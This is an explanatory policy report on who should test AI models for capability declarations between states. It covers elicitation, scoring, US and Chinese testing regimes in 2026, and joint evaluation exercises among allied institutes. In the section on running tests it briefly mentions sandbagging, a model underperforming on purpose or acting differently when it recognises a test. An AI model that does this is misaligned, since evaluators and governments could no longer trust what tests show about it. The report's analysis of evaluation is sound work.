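# Who tests AI systems for declarations between states: national institutes, joint teams or a neutral body

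## What states would declare, and three ways to test it

A capability declaration is a statement by one state to others about what its most advanced AI systems can do, backed by test results. No state makes such declarations today. The idea comes from arms control, where governments that distrust each other have long exchanged figures on their weapons and let the other side check them. An AI declaration would cover abilities, such as whether a country's best model can break into a defended computer network or guide a person with little training through making a pathogen. A government might want this information to avoid overestimating a rival and rushing in response. Or the two may have agreed to take some precaution once any model passes a certain level, so both would need to know when one does.

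The choice of who runs the tests affects almost everything else about the declaration. A state's own institute could test the models made in that state, testers from several states could do the work together, or the states could give the job to an international organisation.

The basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. In the simplest kind, the tester gives the model a fixed set of questions and compares its answers with a key. To test dangerous abilities, testers tend to give the model a practical task, a computer to work on and a few hours to finish. The result is usually the percentage of tasks solved.

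### Why a score is not a count

Under the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side gave the other figures for its missiles, bombers and warheads, and inspectors travelled to bases to check them. The two sides first had to agree on how to count. Under the New START treaty of 2010, for example, each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. But once the rules were settled, an American and a Russian inspector at the same silo would get the same number.

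Two competent testers may get different results from the same AI model. Much of the difference comes from elicitation, the effort a tester puts into drawing out a model's full ability through tools, prompts, extra training or computing time. For example, a model that fails a programming task when it must answer in one go may solve it when it can run its code, read the error message and try again. The score therefore reflects both the model and the tester's effort, and a reader who sees only the percentage cannot separate them.

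Some declarations are much easier to prove than others. A state can prove that its model can do something with one good demonstration, but if it declares that the model cannot do something, its evidence is that its testers tried and failed, and a rival will ask how hard they tried. A test score shows the minimum a model can do, and nobody has a method that reliably finds the maximum. Unfortunately, declarations that a model cannot do something are also the ones that other governments would most like to be able to trust.

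### From model to declared result

Preparing a declaration takes six steps: choosing the model, getting access to it, choosing the tests, running them with enough elicitation, scoring the results, and reporting them. A hypothetical case shows what can go wrong at each step.

Suppose Country A and Country B have each promised to tell the other when its best model can carry out, without human help, at least half of the network break-ins that a professional attacker could manage. A state whose model reached that mark would have to put costly security around it. The leading company in Country A makes a model called Heron. Country A therefore has a reason to want Heron to score low, though under a different agreement or in different circumstances it might prefer a high score to impress its rival.

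Choosing which model to test takes care because Heron is a family of models: the version on sale, a version without the safety training that makes the public one decline harmful requests, and a larger successor that the company's own engineers have used for two months. If Country A tests the version on sale, it can truthfully publish a result for Heron without telling Country B about the successor. It can also do this by accident, because the institute may not know that the successor exists. Even an honest choice becomes outdated, since companies update their models often. Testers can identify a version by recording a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, but a fingerprint doesn't help them find a model that the company never mentioned.

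Next the tester needs access, which can range from sending ordinary queries, as a customer would, to holding the weights and running or retraining the model on its own machines. This step is almost unnecessary with an open-weight model, which anyone can download, but Heron is closed and reachable only through its developer. Through the public service Heron completes 9 of 100 intrusion tasks, mostly because its safety training and the company's filters stop it from trying. With those safeguards off it completes 24. Reporting the first figure would mistake blocked attempts for inability, and a thief who stole the weights could remove the safeguards. If access of any kind runs through the company's servers, the tester also has to trust that the model answering is the one the institute chose.

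The score depends on which 100 tasks the testers choose, and no list perfectly represents everything a professional attacker might do. Country A's testers could replace thirty break-ins on ordinary office networks with thirty on rare industrial controllers, where Heron is weak, and lower the score by fifteen points without lying. Scores that are too high are also common. If the tasks and their solutions have been on the internet, Heron may have learned them in training, in which case a high score reflects memory. Testers guard against this by keeping their test materials secret, but then Country B cannot judge whether the tasks were fair.

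The next step is to run the test. Heron gets its 24 with a bare instruction and the safeguards off. It gets 38 when the testers add a command line, a place to keep notes and a larger budget of computing time. A few weeks of extra training on intrusion work might raise that to 50 or might add nothing, and the testers can't know without trying it. Testers can understate a result most easily at this step, because a partial effort looks the same as a full one. The model may also perform below its ability in a test, which testers call "sandbagging", either because somebody trained it to or because it behaves differently when its surroundings look like a test.

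A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. Suppose the testers give Heron ten. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 10 that is about 0.89, so a model that usually fails a task on one attempt will usually solve it within ten. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that misreads a task once tends to misread it again, so the gain is normally smaller. Heron scores 38 on a single attempt, which is below the agreed half, and 57 if any success in ten counts, which is above it. The right scoring rule depends on the attacker that the two countries have in mind. The ten-attempt score is more relevant if the attacker can retry unnoticed all night, and the single-attempt score if the defenders will lock the attacker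 out after the first failure.

Chance also affects the score. If the 100 tasks are a sample of network break-ins in general, a score of 57 has a standard error of about five points, and the usual 95% interval runs from roughly 47 to 67, which includes the mark of 50. More tasks would narrow the interval, but good intrusion tasks take skilled people a long time to build. Graders also have to read the logs, because a model sometimes finds the answer in a file that the test builders left behind by accident, and sometimes fails because the test machine crashed.

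Finally, Country A could truthfully report to Country B that Heron completes 38% of test intrusions, without disclosing that a newer model exists, that the testers tried each task only once, or that they stopped after four days. To judge the figure, Country B would need to know the model version, the depth of access, the tools, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the scoring rule. The company regards much of this information as a trade secret, and the institute regards it as a guide for attackers.

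### Who controls each step

The three arrangements differ in who holds these six decisions.

In self-testing, a state's own institute or agency tests models made in that state. Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The United States has CAISSI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, formerly called the US AI Safety Institute and then CAISI. If Country A tests Heron this way, Country B sees only the sixth step and must trust Country A on the other five.

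Joint testing means that testers from two or more states plan, run or score the same evaluation together. This covers a wide range of arrangements, some of which check only part of the process. For example, foreign experts who only check the scoring of Heron's logs would detect dishonest grading, but they would miss a badly chosen model or tests run with too little effort. Allied institutes have practised some forms of joint testing in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network).

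A neutral body is an international organisation that tests on behalf of all parties and answers to no single one. It is usually compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes.

| Step | Self-testing | Joint testing | Neutral body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the model | Home state, often on the developer's word | Home state proposes, partners may object | The body, from what the home state discloses |
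| Obtain access | Home institute and developer | Home state decides what foreign testers may touch | The body, under rules that all parties have accepted |
| Choose the tests | Home institute | Partners agree on a common set | The body |
| Run them | Home institute | Partners together, or each on its own | The body's staff |
| Score | Home institute | Partners compare and settle differences | The body |
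| Report | Home government | Partners together, or each for itself | The body, to all parties |

The table shows each arrangement in its full form, but real ones could mix them. A neutral body might write the tests, for example, and leave a national institute to run them. The top row deserves the most suspicion, because under all three arrangements the home state and its companies know what is in their laboratories and the outsiders do not. Even a neutral body with excellent staff could spend a month testing the wrong version of Heron.

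How good an arrangement is depends on four things. The first is credibility to other states, meaning whether Country B would believe the result enough to act on it, for instance by holding back a programme of its own. The second is access, meaning whether the tester can reach the right model, in enough depth, before the result is out of date. A home institute has an obvious advantage here, because it has its own government's law behind it and the company does not have to let foreigners in. The third is protection of secrets. The company worries about its weights and the testers worry about their test materials, and every additional participant is another possible source of leaks. The fourth is staff. People who can build a realistic intrusion task and guide a model through it are scarce, and AI companies pay them well, so an arrangement that needs three teams of them may not be able to recruit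 enough.

Each outsider who joins the testing makes the result more credible to Country B, but also makes access harder to negotiate, secrets harder to keep, and teams harder to fill or coordinate.

### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China, the two leading states in AI, have started to talk about its risks. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed on a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, according to the White House fact sheet quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The fact sheet uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence" or SI, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "AI" for the same two agreements. The governments also promised to speed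 up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), which otherwise found no major breakthrough in the summit.

Some have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone." Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes still found no public statement on who would staff it or what would follow an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

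Testing first came up on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the incident channel before the September summit, said in a speech in New York that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) has the fullest account of the speech, in which Bessent also said the dialogue was meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". Such an exchange could help with the middle of the six steps. If two institutes know how the other picks tasks, how many attempts it allows and how it scores, they can at least interpret each other's results. But the two sides could exchange practices without sharing any results, and Bessent was only describing an expectation.

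Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its limits on advanced AI chips for China. Xi called for closer communication and coordination against AI safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump, who had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, told NBC that both leaders now favoured minimum ones. He did not define "minimum" and spoke against strong regulation the same day, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

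The most specific result came out a day later, from the American side. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Xinhua's report of the meeting mentions neither the pledge nor testing. Neither government had explained how the pledge would work by 28 November, when Udinmwen wrote *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

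None of this amounts to a declaration regime, because neither state has publicly promised to tell the other what its best models can do, share a test result, or let the other check one. An incident alert would warn a rival after something had gone wrong with a model, whereas a declaration would describe the model's abilities beforehand. The military pledge covers how armed forces use AI, so test scores for Heron or any other model would not show whether they were keeping to it. The White House also opposes any drift from dialogue toward global governance of AI, which leaves little room for a neutral body for now. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

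## Self-testing in the United States and China

American officials built their current testing system mainly to learn which models could help hackers and to get those models to defenders early. China's regulator mostly tests whether chatbots give politically acceptable answers. Neither state designed its testing to convince a foreign government, but if either made a capability declaration tomorrow, it would have to draw on the testers and results it already has.

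### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defending government computers. The part on testing gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and a voluntary arrangement under which companies show the government new models before release. The Treasury, the Department of War (through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) share the work. They only have to consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISSI.

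Under the text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the process runs like this:

1. The agencies build a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can approach the government while a model is still in development to find out whether it qualifies.
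3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", on terms that protect the company's secrets.
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

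The order rules out any compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model, and its last section gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

How voluntary this is depends on whether a model is already public. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that companies can't opt out of the label, because the NSA applies it using a benchmark they can neither see nor contest. They can only refuse to hand over access afterwards. Breaking Defense (2026), which quoted Koopman, added that developers may never learn how their models performed, since officials share assessments "as appropriate". But the NSA can't run its benchmark on a model it can't access, so a company can keep an unreleased model from being tested by not coming forward. Unreleased models are the ones a rival would most want to hear about.

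The order's benchmark is also limited to hacking, so it would give the United States no basis for a declaration about, for example, whether an AI system can help someone make pathogens.

The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so if it tested models for a declaration, Beijing would have little doubt that its staff could tell a dangerous hacking tool from a harmless one. For the same reason, Beijing would doubt that the NSA reported its results honestly. The NSA might want to use the best models itself, and its director both helps to set the threshold for a covered frontier model and decides which models have crossed it. If Washington declared that no American model had reached the threshold, Beijing would not know what the threshold was, which tasks the testers had used, or how close the best model had come.

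### The August framework

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time and would not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so policymakers had expected to read it. An official replied that the White House had no duty to broadcast something just because it was unclassified.

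Outsiders' knowledge of the framework comes from people briefed on the meetings that officials held with companies the next day. According to their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk." It excludes open-weight models. During the 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees can use it and detailed logs of who does. Officials from several parts of the administration join the review. Officials encouraged companies to bring models as close as possible to public release and discouraged early versions.

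That preference makes sense if the aim is to check a product before customers get it. It would leave a serious gap in a declaration about a country's most advanced AI, because Country A's institute could fully follow the American framework when testing Heron and never see Heron's successor.

American allies were among those who didn't know the rules of the White House's AI testing framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The White House still hadn't published the framework on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" in a post quoted in Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*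 (2026).

Testing in the United States is called voluntary, but the government may still know a lot about its companies' models. In June it put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market, and worked with the company on security before they came back. It then worked with OpenAI ahead of the release of GPT-5.6 in July, as Forlini recounted. A Chinese analyst would reasonably conclude that Washington can learn a lot about a model when it wants to. This is hard to use in a declaration because outsiders can't tell what the government saw or how thoroughly it looked.

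### Adding an American assessor

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outsider competent to catch a mistake. The federation, a policy organisation, has proposed putting federally funded research centres between the developers and the deciding agencies. These centres are non-profit laboratories that work under long-term government contracts, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and restrictions on outside work keep them from depending on money from the companies they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants published criteria for who counts as a trusted partner.

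A second team that reran the benchmark would probably improve the tests by finding broken tasks, weak elicitation and scoring errors, which are common even among careful testers. The extra time is a drawback when the whole window is 30 days, though the Federation of American Scientists considers it manageable.

The proposal would do much less to reassure a foreign government. The Pentagon would designate the assessors, and the centres on Liu's list already work under its contracts. Beijing would still see a result produced by the NSA and confirmed by Lincoln Laboratory as an American military result. A second assessment addresses whether the NSA might have made a mistake, but a rival's main worry is whether the American government is telling the truth, and another American laboratory can't settle that.

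### CAISSI stops publishing

The United States also has a civilian testing body whose work foreigners could once read. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its focus toward the commercial potential of AI, but kept its testing role, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). It became CAISSI after a presidential order of 29 September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. Reports it published before then carry the older name.

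In spring 2026 the centre's position was weaker than its new testing agreements suggested. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In early May the centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described. Later that month the Commerce Department took the section about the agreements off its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

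The centre then stopped publishing most or all of its reports. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out the new executive order (summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish again, and argued that the centre's public work on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe ones (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

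Two reports still came out after the pause began, both in July and both on Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. They seem to have been narrower than earlier ones. Khanna (2026), in a letter of 13 August from the Democratic side of the House committee on China, complained that the centre no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in 2025, had covered censorship, but the GLM-5.2 report has no section on it.

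The centre has also moved closer to the President. In October the administration planned to transfer three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, to report to Michael Kratsios, the head of its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relied on a report by The Information. By November officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. The AP story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites critics who fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry.

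It also includes the opposite view, that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This view has some merit. The centre has a small budget and has lost staff, and publishing a report cannot force a company to delay a release. The government used export controls when it held back two Anthropic models in June. Testers who are close to the officials with that power are more likely to affect what happens.

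For a capability declaration, however, influence at home matters less than whether the testers can publish something their government dislikes. CAISSI used to do this occasionally. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones on cost and performance, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In May 2026 it reported that the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Publishing both results gave Chinese readers some reason to trust CAISSI, but they have less reason now, particularly since Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model.

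CAISSI's official mandate wouldn't help either, because its duties include guarding against foreign regulation of American technology and ensuring American dominance of international standards, as well as conducting unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

### Who tests in China

Chinese law requires much more pre-release testing than American law does, but most of it has little to do with dangerous abilities. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard from February 2024, since turned into a national standard, requires a bank of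 at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from content that offends "core socialist values" to discrimination and leaking personal data. On a random sample of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

The company runs these tests itself or hires a firm to do it, and officials may then question the model themselves. The regulator publishes lists of services that have completed the filing, without scores. No pass mark covers hacking or help with weapons, and developers don't have to file for models they use only internally. American officials could conclude from a completed filing that a chatbot avoids forbidden subjects and that Chinese officials had a chance to examine it before launch, but they would learn nothing about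 what the model could do to an American power company.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, which its founders presented in Paris in February 2025, is China's nominal counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, and it mainly gives China a voice in international discussions. Its members do the technical work, and the association has no legal power to make a company hand over a model.

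One member, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Since 2024 it has run an AI safety benchmark that deals mostly with content, data security and ethics. In December 2024, an industry alliance it helps to run got seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, to sign voluntary safety commitments. The academy is hardly disinterested, because it runs tests for the companies, writes standards for them and advises the ministry that wants them to grow.

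Shanghai AI Laboratory has published the Chinese work that would be most useful for a declaration. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including hacking, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception. For each area, the laboratory set a "yellow line" for early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking. For biological and chemical risks, the testers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line. This admission is a good sign, because testers who only wanted to reassure would have left it out. But the laboratory is state-backed and develops its own family of models, called Intern, so it is not independent of the government or the industry. The results date from mid-2025, and every leading model has changed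 since.

A former State Department AI official argued in Just Security that American developers test rigorously and publish a lot, while Chinese developers do neither. This goes too far as a description of all of China, given the work in Shanghai, but it fits some of the leading companies better. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it reported strong results in coding and mathematics but none for hacking, resistance to hijacking, or safeguards against misuse, as CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) noted.

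### Checking from outside

The basic objection to self-testing is that a state evaluates its own AI systems. Defenders can reply that this doesn't matter if others can repeat the tests. Others can do this for open-weight models, and the 2026 evidence suggests that repeating the tests is quite a good check.

Most of China's leading models are open-weight. Once a company has posted the weights, a foreign institute can record exactly which version it has, choose its own tasks, run them with as much effort as it likes and score the results. The institute has to rely on the other government's honesty for only the first of the six steps behind a declaration, because it can't know whether a better, unreleased model exists.

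In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It ran the model on cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that its setup was correct. CAISI concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

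To get from nine scores to a number of months, it borrowed a method from exam marking called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI uses a computer to find the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models, including older ones, on 16 benchmarks. It puts the abilities on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. To find the lag, the testers look for an older American model with about the same ability as DeepSeek's, here GPT-5, and count the months between the two releases.

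The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro was about level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were only two months older, on the benchmarks it chose to report. These results are compatible with CAISSI's, because the model does well on some tests and badly on others. In CAISSI's tests, it scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 96% for GPT-5.5, and 44% against 78% on PortBench, a software test that CAISSI built and keeps private.

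A Chinese critic could say that CAISI picked the tests on which DeepSeek looks weak. CAISI says it committed to its list of tests before seeing the results. The critic cannot rerun PortBench, but can rerun CTF-Archive, a public set of 285 hacking puzzles on which the gap was also large (32% for DeepSeek against 71% for the comparison model). The 32% is an estimate from a subset of the puzzles, so a Chinese laboratory with the weights could get a more accurate figure by running the full set in an afternoon or two.

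In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), Britain's institute, UK AISI, made a second measurement with different tasks. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for experts with ten years' experience. They also ran models ten times through "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

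| Who measured | Model | Tests | Closest American model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
| CAISI | V4 Pro | Five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| UK AISI | V4 Pro | Simulated network | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Software, science, mathematics and hacking | GPT-5.2 | About 6 |
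| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 |

The hacking results for GLM-5.2 are encouraging because the two institutes used different short tasks and matched it to the same American model. The institutes are close allies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between an American and a Chinese tester would be, but it suggests that competent outsiders can converge. Z.ai had placed its model between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. In both cases the developer's description was more favorable than the outsiders' results, which were published within about a month of the model's release.

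The table also shows how much a model's estimated lag in months depends on the test. Outside estimates for V4 Pro range from five to eight months. Britain's testers trust their simulated networks less than their short tasks because they have fewer simulated networks. A treaty that measured lag in months would need to name the test tasks.

Even with a model's weights, outside testers have so far established only a minimum for what it can do. UK AISI said its set-up probably understated the open models' capabilities slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. CAISI left GLM-5.2's built-in refusals in place, though anyone with the weights can remove them. In mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower until the testers used a prompt that Z.ai supplies. Its score on ExploitBench, a public test of breaking into the software behind the Chrome browser, also varied, from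 21.4% in CAISI's own report to 24.4% in a joint British and American assessment later that month.

A test result that shows only the minimum a model can do can still disprove a declaration that the model is weak. Kimi K3 is the model assessed in UK AISI and CAISI's joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average it reached step 17 of 32 in an attack on a simulated network, against 28.5 for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In one run out of ten it finished the whole attack. If China had declared that the model could not break into such a network unaided, that run would have proved the declaration false. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20. A Chinese declaration that the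 model cannot gain such control would be consistent with the evidence so far.

### Why the check fails for closed models

America's strongest models are closed, so China cannot test them in the same way. The best available evidence about them is in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2. For comparison, its testers also ran Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, with the companies' outer layer of safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 57.2%, GPT-5.5 40.7%, Opus 4.8 38.1% and GLM-5.2 21.4%. These figures are closer to an American capability declaration than anything the US government has addressed to China.

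A Chinese laboratory would quickly get stuck trying to check the 57.2%. It could run the same tasks, because ExploitBench is public, but the version of Mythos Preview that produced the score is not on sale, and the version with safeguards would block some of the attempts. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't offer their services in China. If the laboratory gained access through an intermediary and measured 30%, it couldn't tell whether CAISSI had exaggerated, the safeguards had interfered, or the company had changed the model since July.

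CAISI did not fully control its tests either. It reported that it downloaded the Chinese weights to its own servers but queried the American models through cloud services. Beijing would therefore have to trust the companies as well as CAISI.

Outsiders, including Britain's institute, have tested closed American models when the companies allowed it. This is a real check on American self-testing, but it depends on the companies' consent, which a Chinese team is much less likely to get than a British one.

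Neither side can check a model that a company keeps to itself, and Chinese companies can also stop publishing weights. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from 2025, and ByteDance's main Doubao models are closed.

For now, the United States can check China's declarations much more easily than China can check American ones. The United States can measure China's best open models within weeks, without any declaration from China. China depends much more on what Americans choose to publish, which has been very little since June. China would therefore gain more from honest American declarations than the United States would from Chinese ones, at least as long as China's best models stay open. American negotiators would presumably want something in return.

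## Joint exercises among allied institutes

A foreign tester who joins the work can watch the home team choose, run and score the tasks, and so doesn't have to take the result entirely on trust. Allied institutes have worked this way since November 2024 through the Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

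The Network held three joint exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. In late 2024 Britain and the United States also tested two unreleased American models side by side. None of these teams had much reason to cheat, so the differences between their results give a rough idea of how much honest testers can disagree.

### Three teams and one model

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B. All three used two public benchmarks, GSM8K (a set of school maths problems) and SQuAD2.0 (a reading test in which some questions have no answer). The American team also ran MMMLU, an exam in fourteen languages. The teams knew the maths and reading tests were too easy to reveal much about a modern model. They wanted to find out how to test together, so their technical staff met every week and wrote down the settings they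 had chosen.

On the maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but Singapore's score was 89.9%, against 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for Britain. The teams then swapped code and logs and read the transcripts together. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), they traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in how long they let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

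Competent testers with access to the model's weights made this six-point error on school maths. If a treaty had set a threshold of 92%, Singapore's first score would have put the model below it and the corrected score above it.

The reading test produced a larger gap, and this time there was no bug to fix.

| Team | Maths problems, % correct | Reading test, F1 score | Prompting on the reading test |
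|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four examples |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions, no examples |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning, no examples |

The F1 score combines precision *P* (how much of the model's answer is right) and recall *R* (how much of the right answer the model gave) as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The American team scored more than nine points above the British team because it had spent extra time improving its instructions to the model, which is a form of elicitation (drawing out what a model can do). All three scores were reported honestly, but a state that wanted a low score could use the British method and defend it without lying.

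The Network's remedy was to report the spread of scores across prompting strategies. For a declaration, it would be more useful to let each side try its own method and record the highest valid score, since a test shows only that a model can do at least as well as its score.

### When a gap between two teams means something

Suppose two teams each draw 100 tasks at random from a large shared pool and run the same model on them. One team reports a score of 62% and the other 54%. A suspicious government might take the eight-point gap as a sign that somebody is cheating.

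The standard error of a score *p* on *n* tasks is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives:

- for the team with 62%, √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) = 0.0485
- for the team with 54%, √(0.54 × 0.46 / 100) = 0.0498

The two samples are independent, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.0485² + 0.0498²) = 0.0696, or about seven percentage points. The gap is therefore 0.08 / 0.0696 ≈ 1.15 standard errors. Two teams using identical methods would get results at least this far apart about one time in four, so the gap is not good evidence that the teams worked differently.

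With 1,000 tasks each, every standard error shrinks by a factor of √10. The standard error of the gap falls to 0.022, so the same eight-point gap is about 3.6 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 3,000 comparisons. Something differed between the teams, but one can't tell from the arithmetic whether it was a bug, weaker elicitation, a different version of the model or fraud.

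Giving both teams the same tasks is more efficient. Suppose they run the same 100 tasks, of which both solve 50, only the first team solves 12, only the second solves 4, and neither solves 34. The scores are still 62% and 54%, but the gap no longer depends on which tasks each team happened to draw. Its standard error is √(12 + 4 − 8²/100) / 100 = 0.039, so the gap is now about two standard errors. Better still, the teams can read the transcripts of the 16 tasks on which they disagree. However, both teams must see the tasks, which is awkward when the tasks are secret.

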